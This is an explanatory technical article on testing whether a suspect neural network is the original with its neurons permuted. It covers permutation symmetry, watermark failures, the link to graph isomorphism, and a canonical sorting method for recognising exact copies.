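# Testing whether a suspected model copy is the original network with its neurons relabelled

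## What does it mean for one network to be a relabelled copy of another?

A relabelled copy of a neural network is a second network that contains the same numbers in a different order and gives the same output for every input. Such copies exist because the order in which a network's internal units are stored has no effect on what the network computes. They matter mostly in ownership disputes, where a company may suspect that a rival's model is a copy of its own. If the units have been reordered, the two files can look unrelated. Testing whether they are the same network is partly a mathematical problem and partly a statistical one.

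### Neurons, weights and biases

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers pass through layers of neurons, and each neuron holds one number, its activation. For example, the network in 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?* recognizes handwritten digits. It has 784 input neurons (one per pixel of the image), two layers of 16 neurons each, and 10 output neurons (one per digit). The two middle layers are called "hidden" because they lie between the input and the output.

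Each neuron after the input layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, with one weight per connection, and adds a number called the bias. It then applies an activation function, a fixed non-linear curve, to the result to get its own activation. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a non-linear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are good. Someone copying a network would take these weights and biases, of which the digit network has 13,002 and large language models have billions.

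It is convenient to write a whole layer at once. If hₗ is the list of activations in layer l, then

hₗ = σ(Wₗ hₗ₋₁ + bₗ)

where Wₗ is a grid (matrix) of weights, bₗ the list of biases and σ the activation function. Row i of Wₗ holds the weights coming into neuron i. The weights going out of neuron i are in column i of the next layer's matrix. In most networks σ also works on each neuron separately: as Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a textbook chapter, explains, one can calculate each activation without looking at the other neurons in the layer. So no neuron's activation depends on which neuron comes first.

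### Swapping two neurons in a small network

The table gives the weights of a network with two inputs x₁ and x₂, three hidden neurons with ReLU, and one output neuron with no activation function. It also gives the weights of a second network in which hidden neurons 1 and 3 have swapped places. The output neuron has a bias of 1 in both networks.

| Position in the hidden layer | Original: from x₁, from x₂, bias, to output | After the swap: from x₁, from x₂, bias, to output |
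|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −1, 0, 1 | −1, 2, 1, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 1, −2, −2 | 1, 1, −2, −2 |
| 3 | −1, 2, 1, 3 | 2, −1, 0, 1 |

For the input x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2, the three hidden neurons in the original network compute 2·3 − 1·2 + 0 = 4, 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, and −3 + 4 + 1 = 2. The output is 1·4 − 2·3 + 3·2 + 1 = 5. In the second network, the hidden activations are 2, 3, 4, and the output is 3·2 − 2·3 + 1·4 + 1 = 5, because the same three products are added in a different order. The outputs also match when ReLU sets a negative value to 0. For x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, the hidden activations are 0, 2, 6 in the original and 6, 2, 0 in the second network, and both outputs are 15.

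The outgoing weights have to move with their neurons. Swapping the hidden neurons but keeping the output neuron's old weights (1, −2, 3) changes the output for the first input from 5 to 9, so the result is a different network.

The inputs can't be swapped either. Exchanging x₁ and x₂ in the example changes the output from 5 to 11, since the two input slots mean different things, such as two different pixels. Output neurons are likewise tied to particular answers. Parts of a network whose order is fixed from outside in this way are called anchors, and they are useful later as fixed starting points for comparing two networks.

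### The rule for any number of layers

A reordering of one layer's neurons is a permutation. We can write it as a matrix P with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. For the swap above, P has the rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Multiplying a matrix by P on the left reorders its rows, and multiplying it on the right by Pᵀ, which is P with rows and columns exchanged, reorders its columns in the same way.

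In a network with L layers of weights, pick any permutation Pₗ for each hidden layer and leave the inputs and outputs in place, so that P₀ and P_L change nothing. The new weights and biases, in the form that *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) gives, are

Wₗ′ = Pₗ Wₗ Pₗ₋₁ᵀ and bₗ′ = Pₗ bₗ

The new network computes the same function as the old one, which can be proved layer by layer. Suppose the new activations in layer l − 1 are the old ones reordered by Pₗ₋₁. The factor Pₗ₋₁ᵀ in the new weights undoes that reordering, because PᵀP is the identity, so the weighted sums in layer l are the old sums reordered by Pₗ. Since the same σ is applied to each neuron separately, the activations in layer l are also the old ones reordered by Pₗ. The inputs are not reordered, so the assumption holds at the start and, by induction, at every later layer. The outputs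 are not reordered either, so they are the same in both networks. Chijiwa (2023), in *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks*, describes the operation as just interchanging the axes of the intermediate activation vectors, with the weights and biases rewritten to match.

The suspect is a relabelled copy of the original, then, if some choice of P₁, …, P_L₋₁ makes these equations hold for every layer.

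Bar-Shalom, Tavory and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, credit Robert Hecht-Nielsen (1990) with the observation that reordering a network's neurons, along with their weights, preserves its function. The same symmetry holds in newer designs. Bar-Shalom and colleagues prove it for a recent kind of network that has a learned curve on each connection instead of a single weight. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), lists it for the attention heads of language models, the parallel components that relate words to one another, where whole heads can trade places. The survey also covers changes to the weights that preserve the function but are not reorderings. One of these is the sign flip, which Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) treated alongside permutations in *On the Geometry of Feedforward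 Neural Network Error Surfaces*. So two networks can be functionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input, without being relabelled copies of each other.

A hidden layer of n neurons can be relabelled in n! ways (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). This gives 6 orderings for the toy example and 16! × 16!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, for the digit network, which has two layers of 16 neurons. Even in a network this small, there are too many orderings to try them all.

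The neurons in a layer have no natural order, either. Before training starts, the weights are random numbers, and the random draw decides which neuron ends up in which position. The randomness is necessary because, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Numerical Stability and Initialization* shows, hidden neurons that all start with identical weights always receive identical updates, so a layer of 256 behaves like a single neuron. A neuron's position therefore carries no information about what it does, but each neuron has its own weights, which move with it when the layer is reordered.

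### The owner, the suspect and the verifier

The situation has three parties. An owner holds the original network and complains. Someone else holds the suspect. A verifier, perhaps an expert whom a court appoints, has to say whether the suspect is a copy. Throughout, the verifier has white-box access to both networks, which means reading the weights themselves and not only sending in questions and looking at the answers. That is a strong assumption, since most commercial models run on their makers' servers. Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, name three settings where it is realistic: model competitions, engineering tests and lawsuits. (A downloadable model gives the same access to anybody.)

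The alternative is black-box checking, which *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) defines as working solely by querying the model and analysing its outputs. Reordering the neurons doesn't defeat such a check, because the outputs stay the same. But similar outputs are weaker evidence of copying, since a model can behave like another without inheriting any of its weights.

What the verifier has to decide also depends on what the suspect might be. There are five possibilities worth keeping apart:

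- An exact relabelled copy, for which the equations above hold for some choice of permutations.
- A relabelled copy that someone then altered, for instance by training it further (fine-tuning), deleting small weights (pruning) or rounding the weights to fewer digits (quantisation). The equations hold only roughly.
- A copy with changed width or depth, which has lost or gained neurons or whole layers, so that no complete one-to-one pairing of neurons exists.
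- A distilled model, which is a new network trained on the original's outputs.
- A separately trained model, which started from its own random weights and may still share the original's design, its training data and much of its behaviour.

The first three descend from the original's weights and the last two do not. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) makes the same distinction in its test of ancestry between language models, and treats a distilled model as unrelated to its source even if it mimics the outputs perfectly. An owner who has lost business to the distilled model might well disagree, but that complaint is about behaviour, and comparing weights can't settle it. The test also returns "incompatible" when the two networks differ in depth or in the width of their main internal channel. Its result is symmetric, so it can establish that two networks share an ancestor, but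 outside records are needed to show which came first.

If we draw each neuron as a dot and each weight as a line with a number on it, an exact relabelled copy gives the same drawing as the original except for the names of the dots. Checking for an exact copy is therefore a version of the graph isomorphism problem. If the copy has been altered, the verifier instead has to check whether some pairing of the neurons makes the two networks agree more closely than unrelated networks would.

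### Why comparing the weights position by position fails

The simplest test, comparing the two files number by number in order, works poorly even on the toy networks, where eight of the thirteen numbers differ. A standard way to score such a comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The six weights into the hidden layer score −0.5, so by this measure the copy is less similar to the original than a random network would be.

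*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison on real language models, mainly to study how the weights change when a developer trains a "base" model further to follow instructions. This training changes nearly all the weight arrays slightly. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, only two small arrays out of 339 stayed identical byte for byte, so a hash (a digital fingerprint of the file) can't identify the copy. But the cosine similarity between the base and instruction-following versions stays above 0.99 in nearly every block of all eight model pairs in the study. A position-by-position comparison therefore recognises a copy that has only had this sort of further training.

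Wang then randomly reordered the 8,960 hidden neurons in one block (one of the repeated units that make up a language model) of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. The block's outputs changed by at most about 0.00001, which is rounding error from adding the same numbers in a different order. But the cosine similarity between this block's neuron weights and those of the instruction-following version fell from about 1.000 to about 0.002. This drop is expected because a random reordering leaves on average one neuron in its old position, however many there are, so nearly every comparison is between two different neurons. Reordering whole attention heads had a similar effect in three models, lowering scores from above 0.99 to between 0.07 and 0.15.

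The study also reports a similarity of about 0.64 between Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and the Qwen2.5-7B base model, from which it was developed through a long further round of training on computer code. This heavily retrained descendant scores far higher than a block that computes exactly the same thing as the original, which scores 0.002. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because 0.64 is an average over all the blocks of a larger model. The score measures whether the neurons have stayed in place, so it is evidence about copying only if they have.

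Thakur and Khoury found that plain weight comparisons easily separated copies from unrelated models on their test sets, as long as nobody had rearranged the copies. After changes that preserved the network's function, those methods lost much of their margin or failed.

### What happened to the watermarks

Some owners hide a message, called a white-box watermark, inside their network during training and later read it out with a secret key. The message can be in the weights or in the activations that certain inputs produce. It ought to be stronger evidence of copying than a resemblance between the two networks, because nobody else's network should contain the owner's message.

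Li and colleagues tested four established watermarking schemes (Uchida, Fan, Residual and MTLSign) on two standard image-recognition networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, trained on three sets of images. They put the watermarks in two layers, one with 64 interchangeable neurons and one with 128, then reordered the neurons in those layers and tried to verify ownership, over 1,000 trials. The share of correct verifications was 0.0% for every scheme on both networks, and it stayed at 0.0% when the networks were also fine-tuned or pruned.

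These networks are small by present standards, but each scheme reads its message from neurons in a fixed order, and any method that relies on neuron positions will fail in the same way on a network of any size. More recent designs also have this weakness. *MeMark* (2026), a watermark for spiking neural networks (whose neurons communicate in pulses), uses a key that stores the positions of particular neurons, and after a reordering those positions correspond to the wrong neurons.

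The message is still in the network, because every watermarked neuron remains with its weights intact. When Li and colleagues used the neurons' responses to specially prepared inputs to put them back in order, verification succeeded again in more than nine out of ten cases where the network had only been reordered.

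## How hard is the question in the worst case?

Without Li and colleagues' specially prepared inputs, a verifier who has only the two weight files must find the order of the neurons from the weights. The time this takes for the least favourable pair of networks of a given size depends on the graph isomorphism problem, whose exact difficulty is an old open question in computer science. This worst case is easy for networks with one hidden layer, but with two or more it is as hard as graph isomorphism, although only for rather strange networks.

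### The network as a graph

A graph consists of points (vertices) and lines between pairs of them (edges). A network can be represented as a graph with a vertex for each neuron, including the inputs and outputs, and an edge for each weight. Each edge is labelled with its weight, and each hidden vertex with its bias and a colour that identifies its layer. Each input and output vertex has a colour that no other vertex has, and each output is also labelled with its bias.

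An isomorphism between two such graphs is a one-to-one pairing of their vertices that preserves every label. Each vertex must be paired with one of the same colour and bias, and the weight between two neurons must equal the weight between their partners. Input 1 is the only vertex of its colour, so it can only be paired with input 1 of the other network, and a red neuron can only be paired with a red neuron. The pairing therefore consists of one permutation Pₗ for each hidden layer, and the condition on the edges becomes Wₗ′ = Pₗ Wₗ Pₗ₋₁ᵀ, the equation that defines a relabelled copy. So two networks are relabelled copies of each other exactly when their graphs are isomorphic.

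The digit network from the previous section becomes a graph with 826 vertices and 12,960 edges. Nearly all of its information is in the labels. Every neuron in a fully connected network has an edge to every neuron in the next layer, so without the weights and biases, any two such networks with layer widths 784, 16, 16 and 10 would give the same graph.

### What is known about graph isomorphism

The textbook version of the problem has no labels. *On the GI-Completeness of a Sorting Networks Isomorphism* (Marinov and Gregg, 2015) states it as deciding whether the vertices of two graphs can be paired one-to-one so that two vertices share an edge exactly when their partners do. A graph's adjacency matrix has a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins vertices i and j, and a 0 otherwise. Two graphs with adjacency matrices A and A′ are isomorphic if and only if A = P A′ Pᵀ for some permutation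 matrix P. The equation for networks has the same form, except that a weight matrix has one permutation for its rows and another for its columns.

A computer can check a proposed pairing by going through the edges, which takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The problem is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. P is the class of problems that can also be solved in polynomial time. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for every problem in NP. Most natural problems in NP have turned out to be either in P or NP-complete. Nobody has shown that graph isomorphism is either, though the question was already well known when Read and Corneil published their survey *The graph isomorphism disease* in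 1977.

For more than three decades, the best general algorithm for graph isomorphism took exp(O(√(n log n))) steps on graphs with n vertices, according to *Testing graph isomorphism using simple quantum circuits* (2026). In 2015 László Babai announced one that takes exp((log n)^O(1)) steps. This running time is quasipolynomial, meaning that the exponent of n isn't fixed but grows only like a power of log n. Harald Helfgott found an error in the analysis in January 2017, and Babai restored the claim on 9 January. *Deterministic n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (November 2026) announces a sharper bound, which is still not polynomial.

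For a graph with about a million vertices (2²⁰) and all hidden constants set to 1, the old bound is roughly 10¹⁶⁵⁶ steps, n^(log₂ n) is about 10¹²⁰, and a polynomial such as n³ is about 10¹⁸. Babai's theorem was a major advance, but it doesn't give a verifier a practical algorithm.

The status of this question needed rechecking because AI systems settled several old problems in complexity theory in autumn 2026. *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that an OpenAI release in October included proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and of the claim that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. In November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The same blog explains the proof in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

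Graph isomorphism has not been resolved in the same way. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 families of theoretical computer science results from the October release, none of which is an algorithm for it. The closest concerns the complexity of Weisfeiler–Leman refinement, which generalises the colour refinement procedure described below. In November, *Combinatorial optimization with bounded subdeterminants* (2026) still described graph isomorphism as not known to be either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete.

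A proof that no polynomial-time algorithm exists looks further off. Since graph isomorphism is in NP, such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which was unresolved when Lance Fortnow wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, 3 December 2026).

There is still fairly good reason to doubt that the problem is NP-complete. If graph isomorphism were NP-complete, Babai's algorithm would give a quasipolynomial algorithm for everything in NP. This would have contradicted the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables for some c > 0. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, so the argument no longer works in that form. But as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the new algorithm still takes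 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps, which is only slightly better than exponential. This is far from a subexponential algorithm for all of NP, and a quasipolynomial one would be much more surprising.

New methods that solve every graph their inventors try appear regularly, but success on test graphs, even very hard ones, is little evidence about the worst case. For example, *Finding graph isomorphisms in heated spaces in almost no time* (Najem and Mouawad, 2026) gives each vertex a signature based on how heat would spread from it through the graph. The method succeeded on all the graph families it was tested on, including some built to defeat isomorphism algorithms. It checks any pairing it finds, so its "yes" answers are always right, but its "no" answers are not guaranteed to be. Najem and Mouawad call the existence of a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm an open question.

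### Colour refinement

Practical isomorphism software doesn't use Babai's algorithm. It builds on colour refinement, which Grohe (2021), in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, also calls naive vertex classification. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give each vertex a starting colour according to its label. If there are no labels, all vertices start with the same colour.
2. For each vertex, list the colours of its neighbours, keeping repetitions and ignoring the order.
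3. Give two vertices the same new colour only if they had the same old colour and have the same list.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when a round no longer splits any group of same-coloured vertices.

In a graph with n vertices and m edges, a round can split colour groups but never merge them, so fewer than n rounds are enough. A good implementation takes O((n + m) log n) steps. For a neural network, each entry in the list in step 2 has to pair a connection's weight with the colour of the neuron at the other end. Grohe notes that most results about colour refinement extend to graphs with real numbers as labels.

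Colour refinement can compare two graphs by running on both at once with shared colour names. Any isomorphism must map each vertex to one with the same colour in every round, so if some colour occurs more often in one graph than in the other, the graphs are not isomorphic. If the colour counts match and no two vertices in the same graph share a colour, only one pairing is possible, and checking whether it preserves the edges determines whether the graphs are isomorphic. Otherwise, colour refinement alone cannot determine this.

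In the toy network with two inputs and three hidden neurons, the hidden biases are 0, −2 and 1, so the neurons have different colours from the start. If all three biases were 0, the neurons would start with the same colour, but the first round would separate all three because their lists would contain different weights. Neuron 1's list, for example, would be (2, x₁), (−1, x₂), (1, output). In the swapped network, the neuron in position 3 would get the same colour as the original neuron 1.

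The procedure fails on very regular graphs. Grohe gives the example of a ring of six vertices and a pair of separate triangles, which the procedure cannot tell apart. Every vertex in both graphs has two neighbours and starts with the same colour, so the vertices never get different colours. One can instead colour pairs of vertices, or larger groups of k vertices. For planar graphs k = 3 is enough, but Cai, Fürer and Immerman showed that no fixed k works for all graphs.

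When refinement stalls, isomorphism software picks a vertex, gives it a unique colour and refines again, then tries each possible partner for that vertex in the other graph. This usually works well, but Neuen and Schweitzer proved that methods of this type take exponential time on some families of graphs.

### Easy kinds of graph

Polynomial-time algorithms do exist for many restricted kinds of graph. Najem and Mouawad list trees, planar graphs, graphs of bounded degree (a result of Eugene Luks) and graphs of bounded treewidth. Babai, Grigoryev and Mount added graphs whose eigenvalues repeat only a limited number of times, and Babai, Erdős and Selkow showed that a simple method handles almost all random graphs. If dense networks belonged to one of these classes by virtue of their shape, the worst case would be harmless. They don't, as the digit network shows:

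| Kind of graph | Meaning | Does the digit network, without its weights, belong? |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | No closed loops | No. Any two inputs and two neurons of the first hidden layer form a loop of four |
| Planar graphs | One can draw the graph on paper without crossing edges | No. Three inputs and three neurons of the first hidden layer already force a crossing |
| Bounded degree | No vertex has more than a fixed number of edges | No. Each neuron in the first hidden layer has 800 edges, and the number grows with the width |
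| Bounded treewidth | Treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree, stays below a fixed limit | No. It is at least 16 here, the width of the first hidden layer, and grows with the width |
| Bounded eigenvalue multiplicity | No eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix repeats more than a fixed number of times | No. The eigenvalue 0 occurs 822 times among 826 |
| Almost all random graphs | Each possible edge is present or absent by the toss of a fair coin | No. Every edge between neighbouring layers is present |

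Any single network has some largest degree, but the bounded-degree entry is useful only when that degree is small, because the exponent in Luks's running time grows with it. A limit of 800 is too large. A network pruned until each neuron has only a few non-zero weights would qualify, if we leave out the zero-weight edges.

Neurons in the same layer have the same neighbours, so the 826-vertex adjacency matrix has only four different rows, one per layer, and the eigenvalue 0 has multiplicity 822. Putting the weights into the matrix still leaves a multiplicity of at least 774, because the 800 vertices in the input and second hidden layers have edges only to the 26 in the other two layers.

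The table describes the graph without its weights, which is trivial to test because it records only the widths. It shows that no general theorem about the graph's shape will cover dense networks once the weights are included. Of these classes, random graphs are the most similar to a real network, because training starts from random weights. This randomness is why a simple sorting method works in practice, but a worst-case analysis has to allow any weights.

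### One hidden layer is always easy

In a network with d inputs, one layer of n hidden neurons and k outputs, each hidden neuron can be written as a row of d + 1 + k numbers: its incoming weights, then its bias, then its outgoing weights. The inputs and outputs have a fixed order, so the columns are in the same order for every network with this design. Relabelling the hidden neurons only reorders the rows.

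Two such networks are therefore relabelled copies exactly when they have the same output biases and the same rows, counting repetitions. Sorting each network's rows in dictionary order and comparing the two lists shows whether the rows match. For the toy network and its swapped version, both sorted lists are (−1, 2, 1, 3), (1, 1, −2, −2), (2, −1, 0, 1).

Even for the worst choice of weights, sorting n rows takes about n log₂ n comparisons, or some 49,000 for a layer of 4,096 neurons. Repeated rows cause no problems, because two neurons with identical rows can go in either order.

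The method works because every weight in the network connects to at least one neuron whose position is known. With two hidden layers, the weights between them connect neurons whose order is unknown in both layers.

### Two hidden layers can encode any graph

Suppose two networks of the same size each have one input, two hidden layers and one output. All biases are 0, and all weights are 1 except those between the hidden layers, which can be any pattern of 0s and 1s. Each network's pattern defines a bipartite graph, whose edges run only between the two layers. The question is whether the two networks are relabelled copies.

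The equations for the input and output weights hold for every choice of permutations, because reordering a list of ones gives the same list. The only remaining condition is W₂′ = P₂ W₂ P₁ᵀ. So the verifier has to decide whether independently reordering the rows and columns of one 0/1 matrix, W₂, can produce the other, W₂′.

This problem is at least as hard as graph isomorphism. Any graph G can be written as a matrix with one row per vertex and one column per edge, with a 1 where the vertex is an end of the edge and a 0 elsewhere. For example, a path with vertices a, b and c and edges ab and bc has the rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). If G is isomorphic to another graph H, the pairing of their vertices also pairs their edges, and reordering the rows and columns of G's matrix to match gives H's matrix.

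Conversely, suppose some reordering of rows and columns turns G's matrix into H's. The row reordering pairs each vertex of G with a vertex of H. Each column of G's matrix has exactly two 1s, in the rows of an edge's two ends. The reordering turns it into a column of H's matrix with 1s in the rows of the paired vertices, so every edge of G goes to an edge of H. Since the columns correspond one to one, every edge of H comes from an edge of G, and the pairing is an isomorphism.

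Marinov and Gregg used this construction to prove that a problem about sorting networks (fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order) is as hard as graph isomorphism. Their matrices have no repeated rows, but a neural network's matrices can have them, and the argument above doesn't need the restriction.

A method that could quickly recognise relabelled copies for any networks with two hidden layers could also solve graph isomorphism quickly. To compare two graphs with 1,000 vertices and 5,000 edges each, one would build two networks, each with hidden layers of 5,000 and 1,000 neurons, and run the method on them.

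### The general problem is no harder

Conversely, the test also reduces to graph isomorphism, for any number of layers and any weights. The test is therefore GI-complete, meaning it is as hard as graph isomorphism up to polynomial factors. To construct the reduction, we start from the labelled graph of a network and remove the labels in three steps.

1. Number the different weights that occur in the two networks. Only whether two weights are equal matters, not their size, so the numbers can serve as edge colours. Do the same with the different combinations of layer colour and bias on the vertices.
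2. Put a new vertex in the middle of each edge and give it the edge's colour. Now only vertices have colours. The digit network grows to 826 + 12,960 = 13,786 vertices.
3. Renumber all the vertex colours 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the same numbers for both networks. To each vertex of colour c, attach c + 1 extra vertices that have no other edges, and then forget the colours.

In the final graph, only the extra vertices have a single edge. An isomorphism preserves the number of edges at each vertex, so it maps extra vertices to extra vertices. It therefore maps every other vertex to one with the same number of extra vertices attached, which means one with the same original colour. So the plain graphs are isomorphic exactly when the labelled ones are.

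The digit network has thousands of different weights, so the last step produces tens of millions of vertices. The graph's size is still polynomial, but wasteful. In practice one can stop after step 2, because standard isomorphism software accepts coloured vertices. Kivelä and Porter (2017) do this in *Isomorphisms in Multilayer Networks* for a broad family of layered networks, including ones with coloured edges, and their graphs grow only linearly with the size of the network. They had applications such as social and transport networks in mind, but the technique also applies to neural networks.

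### Two networks that colour refinement can't separate

A small example shows what the hard cases look like. Both networks have one input x, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. All biases are 0, the activation function is ReLU and every weight is 0 or 1. The neurons a₁ to a₄ in the first hidden layer each receive x with weight 1, and the output adds up the neurons b₁ to b₄ of the second hidden layer. The networks differ only in what the b neurons add up:

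| Neuron | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ | a₁ + a₂ | a₁ + a₂ |
| b₂ | a₂ + a₃ | a₁ + a₂ |
| b₃ | a₃ + a₄ | a₃ + a₄ |
| b₄ | a₄ + a₁ | a₃ + a₄ |

If we draw only the edges with weight 1 between the hidden layers, network A forms a single ring of eight neurons (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, a₃, b₃, a₄, b₄ and back to a₁), while network B forms two separate rings of four. This is the layered counterpart of Grohe's six-ring and two triangles. Triangles can't occur here because a ring between two layers always has an even number of neurons.

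Both networks output 8x for positive x and 0 otherwise, so they compute the same function. For example, when x = 3, every a neuron has the value 3, every b neuron has the value 6 and the output is 24 in both networks.

But networks A and B are not relabelled copies of each other. In B, b₁ and b₂ add up the same two neurons, while no two b neurons in A do, and reordering the neurons can't change that.

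Colour refinement can't distinguish the two networks. It starts with four colours, one each for the input, the a neurons, the b neurons and the output. In both networks, each a neuron has one edge of weight 1 to the input, and two edges of weight 1 and two of weight 0 to b neurons. Each b neuron has two edges of weight 1 and two of weight 0 to a neurons, and one edge of weight 1 to the output. The first round therefore splits no group, and the procedure stops with groups of size 1, 4, 4 and 1 in both networks.

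If a₁ gets its own colour in each network, refinement soon distinguishes the two. In network B, a₂ feeds exactly the same b neurons as a₁, whereas in network A, a₂ and a₄ each share only one b neuron with a₁. The four a neurons in each network are interchangeable, so choosing a different one would give the same result. For a pair this small, trying all 4! × 4! = 576 relabellings would also work.

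The example is also typical of the hard cases in that it contains duplicate neurons. The four a neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, so they have the same activation for every input. The four b neurons are also duplicates of one another. In the networks built from arbitrary graphs above, all the neurons of the first hidden layer are duplicates.

Hard cases always involve duplicates, which are neurons in the same layer that have the same bias and the same incoming weights, and therefore always the same activation. If the first hidden layer has no duplicates, sorting its neurons by these numbers fixes their order. The next layer's incoming weights can then be listed in that order, so its neurons can be sorted in the same way. The test finishes quickly if this works for every layer, and it can get stuck only at a layer that contains duplicates.

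A few duplicates don't make a network hard to test, though. A single pair leaves only two orders to try, and if the pair's outgoing weights are also identical, either order works. A hard case needs large groups of duplicates whose outgoing weights form a pattern so regular that colour refinement can't tell the neurons apart. Random starting weights make this unlikely.

The duplicates in networks A and B are also redundant. If we merge each group into a single neuron and add up the weights, both networks become the same chain of four neurons with weights 1, 2 and 4. An owner who claimed that B was a copy of A would probably care more about this functional equivalence than about the rings.

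## Why is an exact relabelled copy easy to recognise?

The hard cases for graph isomorphism require large groups of duplicate neurons, which trained networks rarely contain. For an ordinary network, a verifier can put the neurons of both networks into a standard order, working forward from the inputs, and compare the two files number by number.

### Sorting from the inputs onwards

The procedure has five steps, and the verifier applies the first four to each network separately:

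1. Write each neuron in the first hidden layer as a row containing its weight from input 1, its weight from input 2 and so on, and then its bias. The inputs are anchors, so the entries come in the same order in both networks.
2. Sort the rows in dictionary order, by the first entry, then by the second where the first entries agree, and so on.
3. Put the columns of the next weight matrix in the same order, so that each neuron keeps its outgoing weights.
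4. The next layer's incoming weights now come in a known order. Repeat the first three steps for that layer and continue to the last hidden layer.
5. Leave the output neurons in place, since they are anchors too, and check whether every weight and bias in the two sorted networks agrees.

The table shows a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, one output and no biases. The suspect has the two neurons in its first hidden layer swapped.

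| Weights | Original | Suspect | Both after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into hidden layer 1 | (0.5, −1), (−2, 3) | (−2, 3), (0.5, −1) | (−2, 3), (0.5, −1) |
| Into hidden layer 2 | (1, 4), (−3, 2) | (4, 1), (2, −3) | (2, −3), (4, 1) |
| Into the output | (2, 5) | (2, 5) | (5, 2) |

If the verifier skipped the third step and sorted the second layer's rows without first rearranging their columns, the result would be (−3, 2), (1, 4) for the original and (2, −3), (4, 1) for the suspect. The verifier would then wrongly conclude that the networks differ.

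If two networks are identical after sorting, they are relabelled copies of each other, because sorting only relabels a network. If they differ after sorting, they are not relabelled copies, provided that no two neurons in a layer have identical rows. This is because relabelled copies have the same set of rows in the first layer, and without identical rows there is only one way to sort them. The columns of the second layer then agree, so the second layers also have the same set of rows, and the argument repeats up to the output.

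### A network with 10²³³³ relabellings

A digit recogniser with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 neurons and 10 outputs has 669,706 weights and biases. The neurons in each hidden layer can be ordered in 512! ways, independently of the other layer, so the network has (512!)², or roughly 10²³³³, relabellings.

The verifier doesn't search through the possible relabellings. Sorting 512 rows takes about 512 × 9 ≈ 4,600 comparisons, and most of these end at the first entry, where the rows already differ. After two such sorts, the verifier only has to move and compare 670,000 numbers, which a laptop does in a small fraction of a second. In general, the running time is proportional to the number of weights, plus about n log₂ n comparisons for each layer of n neurons. If many rows began with the same long run of entries, the time could grow to about the number of weights times log₂ n, which is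 still small.

Ties are extremely unlikely in a network like this. Two neurons in the first hidden layer tie only if all 785 of their numbers agree. If the weights were independent, the chance of a tie anywhere in the network would be below 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, even if any two weights matched one time in a thousand, which is far more often than 32-bit numbers do. Training makes weights depend on one another, but to produce a tie it would have to give two neurons exactly the same numbers.

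The sorting procedure is a special case of colour refinement. Each input starts with its own colour, so each neuron in the first hidden layer gets a list of which weight connects it to which input. These lists all differ, so every neuron gets its own colour. The same happens in each later layer, so one pass from input to output is enough. Colour refinement also works with much less information. According to a theorem in *Smoothed analysis for graph isomorphism* (2024), it almost always gives every vertex of a large random graph its own colour, even though the only information about each pair of vertices is whether an edge joins them.

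Anchors are also useful without any sorting. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks trained to play Atari games. Their 128 inputs were bytes of the console's memory and their 18 outputs were joystick actions. The model named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts, and in 6 of 8 after Kundu shuffled the hidden neurons. It relied on which bytes had unusually large weights (in Breakout, byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position) and which actions the output layer favoured, neither of which changes when hidden neurons are shuffled. As a quick first check, a verifier can list the sizes of the weights leaving each input in both networks. If the lists differ apart from order, neither network is an exact relabelled copy of the other.

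### What to sort by

The sorted network is a canonical form, meaning that it is the same for all relabelled copies. Sorensen (2020) proposed sorted order in a Harvard senior thesis as a "universal basis" for writing down feedforward networks. Most other sorting rules are worse.

The simplest method is to sort the neurons in each layer by bias. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) describes a 1997 algorithm by Rüger and Ossen that flips signs so that every bias is positive, then sorts. But many language models have no biases, so this method can't order their neurons.

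Another rule ranks neurons by the overall size (norm) of their weights. De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023), in *Find the Lady*, tried this on one layer of the image classifier VGG-16 and found that the smallest gaps between norms were only about 0.00001. Rounding the weights to fewer digits scrambled the ranking before it reduced the classifier's accuracy. The small gaps don't matter for an exact copy, but a rule that uses each neuron's whole row of weights has far more information to tell neurons apart.

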